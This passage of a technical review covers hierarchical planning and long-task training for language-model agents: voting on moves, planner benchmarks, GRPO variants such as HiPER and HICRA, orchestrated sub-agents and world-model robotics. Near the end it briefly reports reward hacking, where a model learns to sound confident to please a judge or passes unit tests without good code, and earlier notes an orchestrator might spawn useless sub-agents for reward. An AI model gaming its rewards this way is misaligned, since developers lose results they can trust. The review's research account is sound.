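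Meyerson and colleagues did the decomposition themselves, making each step one move and writing the strategy into every prompt, so that they could isolate execution. They call the automatic discovery of good decompositions an open question. The result shows that a system can follow a suitable plan for a very long time even if the model inside it is fairly weak.

Voting works only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one. If a model gets a move right 40 per cent of the time and its wrong answers agree, requiring a three-vote lead lowers the chance of a correct move to 23 per cent. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found such moves in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces change places. The model o4-mini got most moves right nearly every time but got a few wrong more than half the time. Voting on each move solved the puzzle in 76 per cent of runs with 11 pieces a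 side, 16 per cent with 12 and none with 13.

Their remedy was to make the subtasks larger at the difficult points. When the answers for a move disagree, the program asks the model for the next eight moves, starting from the current position and the one before it, and takes the votes from those sequences. A bad move may lead to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct the move. This raised the success rates to 100, 56 and 76 per cent. Splitting a task into the smallest possible pieces can therefore remove the information that would expose a mistake.

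### Language models against classical planners

PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, set much harder tasks, with up to 477 blocks. They generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from a 2023 planning competition and gave them to language models and to leading classical planners, including two winners of that competition. The models could not use tools, and a program checked every plan. In the latest version of the study, the systems solved this many tasks with the ordinary words and with random strings in their place:

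| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (best classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

These results refute the general claim that language models can't plan, at least for tasks with complete formal rules. Some plans were very long, including one from GPT-5 with 1,729 steps. Newer models have come out since, so the table doesn't show an upper limit on performance.

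Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over the planners comes from two domains with repetitive solutions: Childsnack, which involves making and serving sandwiches, and Spanner, which involves collecting tools and tightening nuts. Gemini solved 89 of the 90 tasks in these domains, while Scorpion Maidu solved 53. In the other six domains, Scorpion Maidu solved more tasks, 181 to 156. The planners usually needed only seconds on one processor core, while the language models used far more computing power. Any valid plan counted, however long, and Corrêa and colleagues note that classical planners keep a clear advantage when the task is to find the shortest one.

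Random names don't fully hide a task. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified four of the domains from their rules alone, for example naming a box-pushing puzzle as Sokoban, so it may have used memorised knowledge of them. It never identified the other four, but it solved 134 of their 180 tasks, seven fewer than with the ordinary names. This counts against LeCun's expectation that a language model would fail to plan outside familiar situations, although a puzzle with new names and explicit rules is only mildly unfamiliar.

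### Which of the three jobs the models do well

Proposing subgoals is the part of the job that language models do best. In 2022 they could already suggest sensible steps for a kitchen robot, and the strongest models can now find long, valid sequences of steps when given a set of rules. But many of their everyday subgoals come from human writing, so these results are weaker evidence that they can invent useful subgoals without human examples.

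Their record at checking is mixed. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put 1,040 questions about planning tasks to open models of up to 27 billion parameters. The answers fitted a statistical model with two separate abilities. One is making local checks, such as whether an action is possible now and what it would change. The other is answering questions about the whole problem, such as whether the agent can ever reach a certain state, or which facts every successful plan must make true at some point. Planning researchers call these facts landmarks, and they are similar to the hallways in the four-room grid.

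Larger models and longer reasoning improved the local checks but hardly affected the questions about the whole problem. The statistical model multiplies the two abilities, so strength in one couldn't make up for weakness in the other. A language model with a 90 per cent chance of success on one and 20 per cent on the other would answer correctly only 18 per cent of the time. Letting the models record visited states and dead ends in files didn't help overall in seven of the eight cases where that set-up worked. These models are much smaller than Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose results suggest that the weakness may shrink in stronger systems. Still, a model that can confirm each step but misses that the goal has become unreachable may confidently continue with a plan that can't succeed.

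How well a model carries out a plan depends most on the system around it. SayCan failed many tasks because its robot performed skills clumsily, and reasoning models lost their place in the Tower of Hanoi. MAKER completed a million moves with a weaker model because people had fixed the steps and a program compared the answers. Voyager could repair its programs because the game returned an error message when one failed. Much ordinary work has neither a fixed list of steps nor immediate feedback, so an agent has to notice when something has gone wrong and change its plan. Developers have since tried to train this ability directly by applying reinforcement learning to whole tasks.

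## Reinforcement learning trains agents on long tasks, 2024 to 2026

Reinforcement learning gives a language model practice at finishing tasks, which it doesn't get from learning to predict text. The model attempts each task several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the higher-scoring ones.

The score usually comes from an automatic check, such as comparing an answer with the correct one or running tests on code. Researchers call this a verifiable reward. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines it as 1 if the final answer is exactly correct and 0 otherwise. Nobody has to grade the attempts by hand, so developers can run a great many of them. The Chinese company DeepSeek popularized the approach in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1, a model it trained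 this way to reason about mathematics and code.

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the training as a decision process. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, an action is the next token, and the reward is normally 0 until the text is complete. An agent works in turns, writing a command such as "go to the fridge" and receiving a description of what happened before it writes the next command. It still typically gets its only reward at the end.

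### Comparing attempts with each other

A reward of 1 means little by itself, since the task may have been easy. The training program needs to know whether an attempt went better than expected. One common method, PPO, trains a second network to predict the expected return. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, does without the second network and compares several attempts at the same task. The advantage of attempt i is

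Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose an agent in a simulated house has to clean a cup and put it in a cabinet, and only the first of four attempts succeeds. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the mean is 0.25. The standard deviation is √((0.75² + 3 × 0.25²)/4), or about 0.43. The successful attempt gets an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25/0.43, or about −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the first attempt and lowers the probability of those in the other three. If two attempts had succeeded, each success would have had an advantage of +1 and each failure −1, so a success gets a larger advantage when successes are rarer.

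If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026), which trains a small model to divide up work, deals with this by filtering its mathematics questions before training. Its developers had a model try each question eight times and removed those it always got right or always got wrong. GRPO therefore works best on tasks the model can already do some of the time, which makes it hard to begin training on long tasks.

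### The same credit for the plan and the comma

In its basic form, GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. In the successful attempt, the decision to wash the cup before going to the cabinet gets +1.73, and so does the punctuation. If one of the failed attempts followed the same good plan but the agent typed the wrong cabinet's name at the end, the plan gets −0.58 along with the wrong name.

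These mistakes tend to cancel out over many attempts, because good plans turn up more often in successes than in failures. But the longer the attempt, the less any one decision affects the result, and the more attempts it takes to tell a good decision from a lucky one. *HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent may write tens of thousands of tokens before it gets any meaningful feedback. In successful attempts by agents trained with flat methods, the paper found that the actions already fell into stretches, each serving one subgoal, although the training did not require this. The agents still tended to abandon a stage halfway or repeat an action that did nothing.

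### Credit for each subgoal

HiPER makes these stretches explicit. At every turn, one language model writes a decision to keep or switch its subgoal, then the subgoal itself, then an action. The subgoal is free text, so nobody has to list the options in advance, as in the older hierarchical methods. The model chooses its subgoals as it goes, without committing to a full plan at the start.

The training program then scores the three decisions separately. It trains a network to estimate two expected returns: V_high(s), when the agent is about to choose a new subgoal in state s, and V_low(s, o), when it is pursuing subgoal o in state s. In the simplest version, the credit for choosing a subgoal is the reward collected while pursuing it, plus V_high at the end, minus V_high at the start.

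Suppose V_high is 0.5 when the agent begins the cup task. The agent chooses to find the cup, and V_high rises to 0.7 after it does, so that choice gets a credit of +0.2. It then chooses to go to the cabinet without washing the cup, and V_high falls to 0.3, so that choice gets −0.4. GRPO would have given both choices the same credit. The full method also passes back some credit from later subgoals and scores each action in a similar way within its subgoal.

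The credit for keeping or switching is

(q − β) × (V_high(s) − V_low(s, o))

where o is the current subgoal, q is 1 if the agent switched and 0 if it didn't, and β is the probability that it would switch. If a fresh subgoal is worth 0.6, the current one is worth 0.4 and β is 0.3, switching gets 0.7 × 0.2 = +0.14 and keeping gets −0.3 × 0.2 = −0.06. In option-critic, an upper level that always picked the best option could make stopping more likely but never less. HiPER avoids that trap because V_high is the average result of choosing afresh, so keeping the current subgoal can come out ahead. In training, the agents switched often at first and later settled into keeping a subgoal for several turns.

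### Folding away finished work

*HIPIF* (Diao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a further problem: an agent loses track of where it is as the record of its actions grows. The agent in this paper also works on one subgoal at a time. When it judges a subgoal finished, the program replaces the history of that stage with a short record of the subgoal and its result. The agent then sees only the task, the short records of earlier stages and the full history of the current stage.

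In one test, the agent had to put two rolls of toilet paper in a toilet. A version without subgoals or folding placed the first roll, lost track of having done so, and went back to it. A version that had subgoals but didn't check whether each one was complete tried to place the second roll before finding one. The full version kept searching, found a second roll and completed the task.

Diao and colleagues reward good subgoals indirectly, by subtracting points for clear mistakes. A subgoal loses points if it mentions an object that isn't there, or if it ends with a message such as "Nothing happens" in an attempt that otherwise succeeds. The agent also loses points for repeating an action that gets the same response, and for output in the wrong format. The program adds each step's penalties to the final reward, then compares the steps across the group with the GRPO formula. If success is worth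 1 and the penalty for a repeated action is 0.1, the repeated step in a successful attempt scores 0.9 while the steps around it score 1.

### More weight on planning words

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, keep the model's output as it is and change only how much credit each token gets in training. Their method, HICRA, gives extra weight to planning tokens, which are those in phrases such as "let's try a different approach". To find these phrases, they collected three- to five-word phrases from successful solutions to reasoning problems, grouped those with similar meanings, and kept the groups that appeared in the most solutions. All other tokens count as execution.

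For planning tokens, HICRA replaces the advantage A with A + 0.2|A|. Wang and colleagues' version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the four attempts at the cup task would have advantages of 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. HICRA raises these to 0.90, −0.20, −0.20 and −0.20 for planning tokens. A planning phrase that appears once in every attempt would get a total credit of zero under GRPO but +0.30 under HICRA. The method therefore encourages planning phrases in general, including some that made no difference to the result. Wang and colleagues see this as a way to make the model explore more strategies.

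The method is based on observations of ordinary GRPO training. Models first became more certain about calculations and other routine steps, and then accuracy rose along with the variety of planning phrases. GPT-4o sorted the models' failures by cause, and planning errors fell more than other errors did. This suggests that the models were learning to plan, but the evidence is a correlation. Longer solutions contain more phrases of every kind, and a model can write "let's try a different approach" without finding a better one.

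### How large the gains are

All three teams compared their method with GRPO on small open models. The HiPER and HIPIF teams tested theirs in text-based simulated worlds. ALFWorld and VirtualHome involve household chores, ScienceWorld involves simple experiments, and WebShop is an online shop where the agent has to buy a product that fits a description. HICRA's tests include AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The figures are percentages of tasks solved.

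| Method | Test | Model | GRPO | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiPER | ALFWorld | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 71.1 | 95.3 |
| HiPER | WebShop | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 56.8 | 71.4 |
| HiPER | ALFWorld | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 85.4 | 97.4 |
| HiPER | WebShop | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 66.1 | 83.3 |
| HIPIF | ALFWorld | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 73.4 | 96.1 |
| HIPIF | VirtualHome | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 46.9 | 63.3 |
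| HIPIF | ScienceWorld | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 43.1 | 64.8 |
| HICRA | AIME 2024 | Qwen3 Instruct, 4 billion | 68.5 | 73.1 |
| HICRA | AIME 2025 | Qwen3 Instruct, 4 billion | 60.0 | 65.1 |
| HICRA | AIME 2024 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.9 | 8.3 |

HiPER helped most with chores that have several dependent stages. With the larger model, it raised success at finding and placing two objects from 75.9 to 95.5 per cent. Part of the gain comes simply from asking the model to write subgoals. When Peng and colleagues gave PPO the same three-part format with the smallest model, its score on ALFWorld rose from 68.2 to 81.3 per cent. HiPER's way of assigning credit accounts for the remaining 14 points. The format didn't help GRPO, whose score fell from 71.1 to 69.8 per cent.

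HiPER lost its lead when a rival team, Diao and colleagues, tested it on the 3-billion-parameter model. It scored 88.3 on ALFWorld, well above GRPO but below GiGPO, a flat method that scored 93.8. On VirtualHome and ScienceWorld, it did slightly worse than GRPO. Researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than a competitor's, so the test doesn't refute the original result, but it does show that the gain is fragile.

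GiGPO credits individual steps without using subgoals, by comparing the actions that different attempts took from the same state. In Diao and colleagues' tests, it achieved roughly 70 to 90 per cent of HIPIF's improvement over GRPO, depending on the benchmark. Nachum and colleagues similarly found in 2019 that, with simulated robots, a learner without a hierarchy could get most of the benefit of one by other means. In these small environments, assigning credit precisely seems to matter more than setting explicit subgoals.

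HIPIF's remaining advantage may also come as much from memory as from planning. On ALFWorld, the agent used about 17,000 input tokens per attempt with subgoals and folding, and 38,000 without them. Removing both lowered its score from 96.1 to 73.9 per cent, but the experiment doesn't separate the effect of choosing subgoals from that of reading a shorter history.

HICRA's gain on AIME 2024 equals between one and two more correct answers out of 30. HICRA beat GRPO on nearly all the mathematics tests with the Qwen models, but the results with Llama were mixed. None of the tests in the table involved acting in an environment. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, treats it as an open question whether methods that work for written reasoning will also work for agents in real environments.

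ALFWorld has only six kinds of chore, and the agents practise all six. GPT-4o completed 48 per cent of the tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro 60 per cent in Diao and colleagues' tests, using ordinary prompting without this practice. Both scored far below the trained 3-billion-parameter model. Practice can therefore make a small model very good at a narrow set of multi-stage tasks, but these results don't measure how well it would do with a new kind of goal.

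### Subgoals inside a sequence model

In HiPER and HIPIF, the model writes its subgoals down. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) looked for subgoals in a model's internal activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and output. They trained sequence models from scratch to predict the next action of expert agents that visited coloured places in a certain order. Some agents moved around a grid and others controlled a simulated four-legged robot. The recordings of these agents used for training contained no rewards, and no labels showing where each agent was heading.

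In the grid world, a simple classifier could still identify the current destination from the model's activations. The researchers could also set the destination by replacing e, the list of activations at the middle of the network, with e + Ue, where U is a matrix trained for one colour. With the matrix for blue, the model headed for blue and worked out the individual movements itself. Applying the matrices in the right order got the model to complete routes that were longer than any in the recordings and visited the colours in new orders.

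Kobayashi and colleagues then trained a second network, the metacontroller, to find the matrices and when to change them from the recordings alone, without the labels people had supplied before. During training, it could see the rest of each recording in advance. It learned to keep one matrix for many steps and to change it almost exactly when the expert changed destination. In effect, it had discovered a set of options, with their stopping rules, inside a model that had learned only to predict one step at a time.

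The reward in the final test was 1 for completing a whole route and 0 for anything else. A model choosing ordinary actions had about a one-in-a-million chance of success, so 99.9 per cent of the time, all the attempts in a group of a thousand would fail and GRPO would learn nothing from them. GRPO failed to learn within a million attempts. The researchers' method, internal RL, explores by choosing what the metacontroller does, so it tries out sequences of destinations instead of sequences of movements. It reached a high success rate, but it failed when the program forced a new choice at every step and when the researchers trained the sequence model and the metacontroller together. In the second case, the metacontroller usually made one choice at the start and kept it for the whole route.

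This is good evidence that learning to predict the next step can produce representations of longer-term aims, and it shows how much those aims can speed up exploration. But by design, every task consisted of subgoals the model had already seen experts pursue, so the agent only had to recombine them. Kobayashi and colleagues advise caution because the setting was so controlled, and they have not yet tried the method on large language models.

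### Training a model to delegate

A model can also split a task among several agents that work at the same time. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2.5 model to do this with an orchestrator, which can create a sub-agent just as it takes any other action. According to the company's *Kimi K2.5* announcement, the orchestrator can direct up to 100 sub-agents through 1,500 coordinated steps, without people setting roles or workflows in advance.

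Only the orchestrator learns during training, while the sub-agents stay frozen and their steps don't count towards the training objective, according to the technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026). InfoQ (2026) says this design addresses problems including unstable training and uncertainty about which agent deserves credit. If the sub-agents were learning too, the same instruction would have different results as training went on, as it did for the managers in feudal learning. And if the team failed, it would be hard to tell whether the orchestrator had divided the work badly or a sub-agent had done its part badly.

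The orchestrator also tended to give everything to a single agent. Moonshot therefore rewards it for creating sub-agents as well as for completing the task. This reward could teach it to create sub-agents that contribute nothing. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, describes a measure called critical steps that Moonshot uses to penalise this. K2.5 is the only industrial system in the survey whose developer has publicly said that it trained the orchestrator with reinforcement learning. Moonshot has not published enough about the data and comparisons for others to reproduce the result, so outsiders can't tell how much the training contributed. For the later K2.6, the company gives higher limits of 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps.

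The number of agents working at once is a poor measure of how well a model divides up a task. *SwarmBench* (2026) also measures the time saved, as the time the subtasks would take in sequence divided by the time they actually took. Three ten-minute subtasks done in parallel take 10 minutes instead of 30, a gain of 3. If one subtask takes 28 minutes and the other two take one minute each, three agents still start at once, but the gain is only 30/28, or about 1.07. Of the models tested, K2.5 had the most sub-agents running at once, but its time gain was no higher than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. The orchestrator has to find subtasks that are independent and similar in length, which is harder than finding many subtasks.

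### New ability or better selection

GRPO strengthens what the model already does in some attempts, so it may only select among abilities the model had from the start. Yue and colleagues tested this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training teaches new abilities, the trained model should solve problems that the original model never solves, however many attempts it gets.

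Suppose a test has two problems. The original model solves the first in 10 per cent of attempts and the second in 2 per cent. Training raises the first figure to 90 per cent and lowers the second to zero. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 45 per cent and the original averages 6 per cent. With 128 attempts per problem, the original model almost certainly solves the first and has a 92 per cent chance of solving the second, so it averages 96 per cent, while the trained model averages 50 per cent because it never solves the second.

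Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. To check whether the original models were just guessing, the team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in one benchmark. The original model had at least one valid solution for 24 out of 25. The researchers concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but does not enable it to solve problems it couldn't solve before. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, did expand the range of problems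 it could solve.

In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia argued that the training had been too short. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, including logic puzzles. On some of these tasks, the trained model succeeded where the original failed no matter how many attempts it was given. The gains were largest where the original model was weakest. On some mathematics tests, the researchers also found the same narrowing that Yue and colleagues reported.

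*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that models from three families improved, both when given one attempt at a problem and when given 256. The method finds problems at the edge of what a model can do, has a teacher guide the model through them, and then applies reinforcement learning. The new reasoning patterns come from the teacher, so the result fits Yue and colleagues' finding about distillation.

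The evidence suggests that short training on familiar kinds of problem mostly selects among behaviours the model already has, and that longer training can add new ones where the model starts out weak. Kobayashi and colleagues' experiment fits this, since GRPO reproduced stretches of behaviour from the recordings but never explored new combinations of them. None of this settles what happens with agents. Yue and colleagues mainly studied problems that a model answers in one go, and they name longer training and interaction over many turns as ways to get past the limit. In Peng and colleagues' tests, before training, the larger model never completed a chore that involved heating something, and afterwards it did so 96 per cent of the time. That looks like a new ability, but a few rounds of testing can't distinguish a zero chance of success from a very small one, and the model could also have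 learned from practising the other chores.

Reinforcement learning may matter for long tasks even if it only makes an agent choose more reliably among actions it could already take. Raising the agent's success rate on each subgoal from 50 to 95 per cent raises its chance of completing ten in a row, with no chance to fix failures, from about 0.1 to 60 per cent. The agent could then complete a project that was practically out of reach before.

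### Goals without an automatic check

All of this training depends on a reliable score, which a program can provide when the goal is to put a cup in a cabinet but not when it is to write a good strategy for a charity. Yang and colleagues describe two main substitutes. Developers can train a reward model on people's judgements about which of two answers is better, or ask a language model to act as the judge. Either can be wrong, and a model in training may find answers that score well for the wrong reasons, which is called reward hacking. For example, if the judge gives higher scores to confident language, the model will learn to sound confident. Diao and colleagues penalise only obvious errors, partly to reduce this risk.

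GRPO can make an unreliable judge's errors worse. Suppose four strategies are equally good, but the judge scores them 0.71, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.69. The standard deviation is only about 0.007, and dividing by it gives advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The noise in the scores therefore pushes the model towards the first strategy almost as strongly as the one success in four attempts did in the cup task. Leaving out the division, as Wang and colleagues do, keeps this push small, but the judge's scores are still unreliable.

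Scoring the intermediate steps of an open-ended task is difficult too. People have labelled individual steps of mathematical reasoning by hand, but this is expensive, and Yang and colleagues cite research in which labels estimated by a program were often worse. Labellers in mathematics at least agree on what a correct step is. Two experienced managers may disagree about whether a charity should begin by surveying its donors or by cutting its costs, and it may be years before the results show who was right.

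Developers can write checks for the parts of a goal that are easy to measure, but the model then learns those parts rather than the whole goal. A coding agent trained on unit tests learns to pass them, whether or not the code is easy to maintain. GRPO also needs several attempts from the same starting point. This is easy to arrange in a simulated kitchen, but a company can't launch the same product eight times to compare plans.

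## Hierarchical planning in world models and robots, 2022 to 2026

An agent that can't try a plan repeatedly in reality may still be able to try it in a world model, a learned predictor of what its actions will do. LeCun wants to build planners this way instead of from language models. His position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes an agent whose world model predicts at several levels of abstraction and over several timescales.

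### A slow model above a fast one

A model that predicts video pixel by pixel has to guess the movement of every leaf on a tree, which is impossible and of no use to a driver. LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder E turns each observation into a list of numbers, its representation. A predictor P takes the representation of the present observation x and an action a, and predicts the representation of the next observation y. Training reduces the error

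‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖

Because the encoder learns too, it can leave out details that nobody could predict. But it could also give all images the same representation, which would make the error zero and the model useless, so designers have to add something to the training to prevent this.

In the hierarchical version, an upper model predicts further ahead than a lower one, and in less detail. On the trip to Paris, the lower model might predict where the traveller's hand will be in half a second, while the upper one predicts that the traveller will be at the airport in an hour. The upper model's predicted states become targets for the lower level. Nobody has to list the possible subgoals, because a target is a point in the space of representations.

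### One planning cycle

Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, built a two-level planner of this kind, with LeCun as a co-author. A person gives their robot arm a picture of the goal, such as a cup in its new place. The system then plans as follows:

1. The encoder turns the current camera image and the goal picture into representations.
2. The upper level tries out sequences of macro-actions. A macro-action is a short list of numbers that stands for a stretch of movement. A network learned to produce these lists by compressing stretches of movement from robot recordings.
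3. For each sequence, the slow model predicts the final representation, and the program measures its distance from the goal's. It samples many sequences, keeps the best, samples new ones close to those, and repeats.
4. The first state that the slow model predicts along the best sequence becomes the subgoal.
5. The lower level searches in the same way for primitive actions that, according to the fast model, would bring the arm closest to the subgoal.
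6. The arm performs the start of that plan, the camera takes a new image, and both levels plan again.

A toy example shows what the upper level adds. A gripper stands at position 0 on a line, a cup stands at −3, and the goal picture shows both at 4. Suppose the planner tries to minimize the sum of their distances from 4, which starts at 4 + 7 = 11. Moving the gripper three steps right lowers the total to 1 + 7 = 8, while moving it three steps left to fetch the cup raises the total to 7 + 7 = 14. A planner that looks only three steps ahead therefore goes right and leaves the cup behind. An upper level that plans with two larger moves, going to the cup and carrying it to 4, can predict that they bring the total to 0. It sets the gripper at −3 as the first subgoal, so every step left now counts as progress.

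### LeCun's case against language models

In slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) pointed out that any ten-year-old can learn to clear the dinner table in one go, and that any house cat can plan complex actions. On the Lex Fridman Podcast that year, he gave several technical reasons for thinking that language models won't match them:

- A language model writes one token at a time, and each token may take the answer off course. If that happens independently about once in a thousand tokens, an answer of 1,000 tokens stays on course 37 per cent of the time and one of 10,000 almost never.
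- The model does the same amount of computation for every token, however hard the question is. A planner that searches can go on searching when the problem is harder.
- Text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. LeCun estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, some fifty times as much as the text that trains a large language model.

The first two arguments look weaker now than when they were made. Errors don't have to accumulate if something catches them, as MAKER showed by making a million correct moves. Reasoning models can spend more computation on a hard problem by writing more tokens before they answer. The argument about the physical world is stronger, and robots are the natural way to test it.

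LeCun still holds this view. His company, AMI Labs, is named after "advanced machine intelligence", the term he used in the Harvard slides for systems that can, among other things, learn world models from sensory input.

### How far the design has got

Meta's V-JEPA 2, from 2025, learned to represent video, and a version called V-JEPA 2-AC also learned to predict the effects of a robot arm's actions. V-JEPA 2-AC plans at a single level. It could reach for and grasp objects in unfamiliar places, but in the original tests of longer tasks, people gave it pictures of the intermediate steps. Zhang and colleagues removed those pictures and compared the same model with and without a higher level of planning. They also tested two other world models in simulation. In Push-T, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a given position, and in the mazes, it navigates layouts it has never seen. The figures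 are percentages of successful attempts.

| Task | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Real arm: pick up a cup and place it | 0 | 70 |
| Real arm: pick up a box and place it | 0 | 60 |
| Real arm: open or close a drawer | 30 | 70 |
| Push-T, goal 25 steps away | 84 | 89 |
| Push-T, goal 75 steps away | 17 | 61 |
| Maze, nearest goals | 100 | 100 |
| Maze, furthest goals | 44 | 83 |

Part of the gain comes from making fewer predictions in a row. To predict two seconds ahead, the arm's fast model takes up to 16 steps, with errors carrying over from each step to the next, while the slow model takes one. The fast model was more accurate up to about one second ahead, and the slow model beyond one and a half seconds.

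This is progress on the part of the design that sets targets and pursues them, but over short time spans. The arm's upper model learned from stretches of at most four seconds. Both levels also use the same representation, whereas the point of LeCun's hierarchy was for the upper level to describe the world more abstractly. The upper model learned to predict from one moment in the recordings to another, and these moments were random or evenly spaced rather than chosen to mark meaningful stages. Planning a trip to Paris would need several more levels, and nobody has yet shown how a system would learn them.

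### When the upper level picks bad targets

Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tried the same idea on LeWorldModel, a much smaller JEPA that LeCun and others had published earlier in the year. They froze the existing model and trained an upper level on top of it, with macro-actions that each summarise up to 15 primitive ones. In Push-T, the simple version of this hierarchy made the planner worse:

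| Steps to the goal | One level | Two levels, free search | Two levels, restricted search | Restricted search, subgoals fixed at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 94% | 89% | 89% | 71% |
| 50 | 53% | 39% | 49% | 64% |
| 75 | 18% | 15% | 33% | 22% |

To find the cause, Caselli and colleagues replaced the upper level's subgoals with states that actually occurred later in the recordings. Success at 50 steps rose to 73 per cent, so the lower level could follow good subgoals.

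They then checked the upper model's predictions over two stages. With macro-actions from the recordings, the error was 0.08 at the first stage and 0.22 at the second. With macro-actions chosen by the search, it was 0.35 and 0.01. The chosen macro-actions brought the model's prediction almost exactly to the goal, but through an intermediate state that was badly wrong, and that state was the lower level's only instruction. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes this as a general danger: a planner that optimises inside a learned model is in effect searching for the model's errors, and a hierarchy makes this worse if nobody checks its larger steps against real execution.

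The remedy was to keep the search close to macro-actions that occur in the recordings (the "restricted search" in the table). At 50 steps, restricted search beat the flat planner only when the agent also chose its subgoals once and kept them. At 75 steps, keeping them made results worse, probably because the agent couldn't correct a bad plan. In a second task, moving a cube, restricted search raised the success rate at the longest distance from 53 to 69 per cent and made little difference at shorter ones. All these figures are for the best settings the team found for each method, so they somewhat overstate performance.

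Zhang and colleagues used a larger model and also used macro-actions from training to bound the search, reaching 61 per cent at 75 steps. Together, the two studies suggest that an upper level helps if its subgoals stay within the range of the lower level's training. HIRO had a similar problem in 2018, when its upper level could set a subgoal that required a robot to walk through a wall.

### Robots with a planner and a controller

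Most robot developers combine the two approaches. A model trained on language and images selects the next step, as in SayCan, and a learned controller produces the movements. The controller is often a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs motor commands. In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence combined both functions in one system, π0.5. The system can generate the next subtask in words, and a smaller network within it then generates the movements. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, from the same year, uses one model to plan and another to act.

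Stronger language models have led some researchers to drop the learned controller in the middle. In *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's Astra model calls ready-made skills for walking, picking things up and opening drawers. The system also records where it has seen things. In demonstrations, a humanoid robot tidied a kitchen it had not seen before and fetched medicine that was out of view.

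### A hundred household tasks

The BEHAVIOR Challenge is a yearly contest in simulated houses, with tasks such as cooking a brisket or making microwave popcorn. The 2026 edition has 100 tasks, which take a person operating the robot about six minutes on average. Each task comes with 200 recordings of people doing it. The main measure, the Q-score, gives partial credit, so a robot that meets three of a task's four goal conditions scores 0.75 without completing the task.

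The winner of the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge completed 12.4 per cent of its attempts, according to the *Challenge Leaderboard*. A year later, the system described in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) completed 41.2 per cent and came second. It builds on a model that learns to predict future images and actions together. An updated version of the 2025 winner, described in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026), came ninth. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), from a group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, reports a slightly higher score than He and colleagues', from the group's own tests on the public versions of the tasks.

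| System | Tasks | Who ran the test | Q-score | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner, 2025 | 50 | Organisers | 0.26 | 12.4% |
| He and colleagues, 2026 | 100 | Organisers | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, 2026 | 100 | The developers | 0.641 | 45.4% |
| Larchenko and colleagues, 2026 | 100 | The developers | 0.446 | 27.3% |

Easier tasks don't explain all of the rise. On the 50 tasks that appear in both years, Larchenko and colleagues' learned controller improved from 0.260 to 0.371, with a quarter less time for each attempt.

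People supplied most of the subgoals. Human operators demonstrated every task, and annotators labelled the skills in the recordings. Larchenko and colleagues used the labels to divide the tasks into 413 stages, after finding that stages of equal length matched the real steps poorly. Another team, He and colleagues, used stages of equal length and did better overall. Exact boundaries may therefore not matter much, although the two systems differ in many other ways.

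### What goes wrong

Larchenko and colleagues report that a single failed grasp ends many attempts. The human recordings contain almost no recoveries, so the controller hasn't learned what to do after a failure. The team first used a language model to monitor for problems and let Astra take over for short periods, but found no gain they could attribute to this. On tasks such as attaching a camera to a tripod, Astra handed control back to a policy that couldn't do the precise step, and every attempt scored zero.

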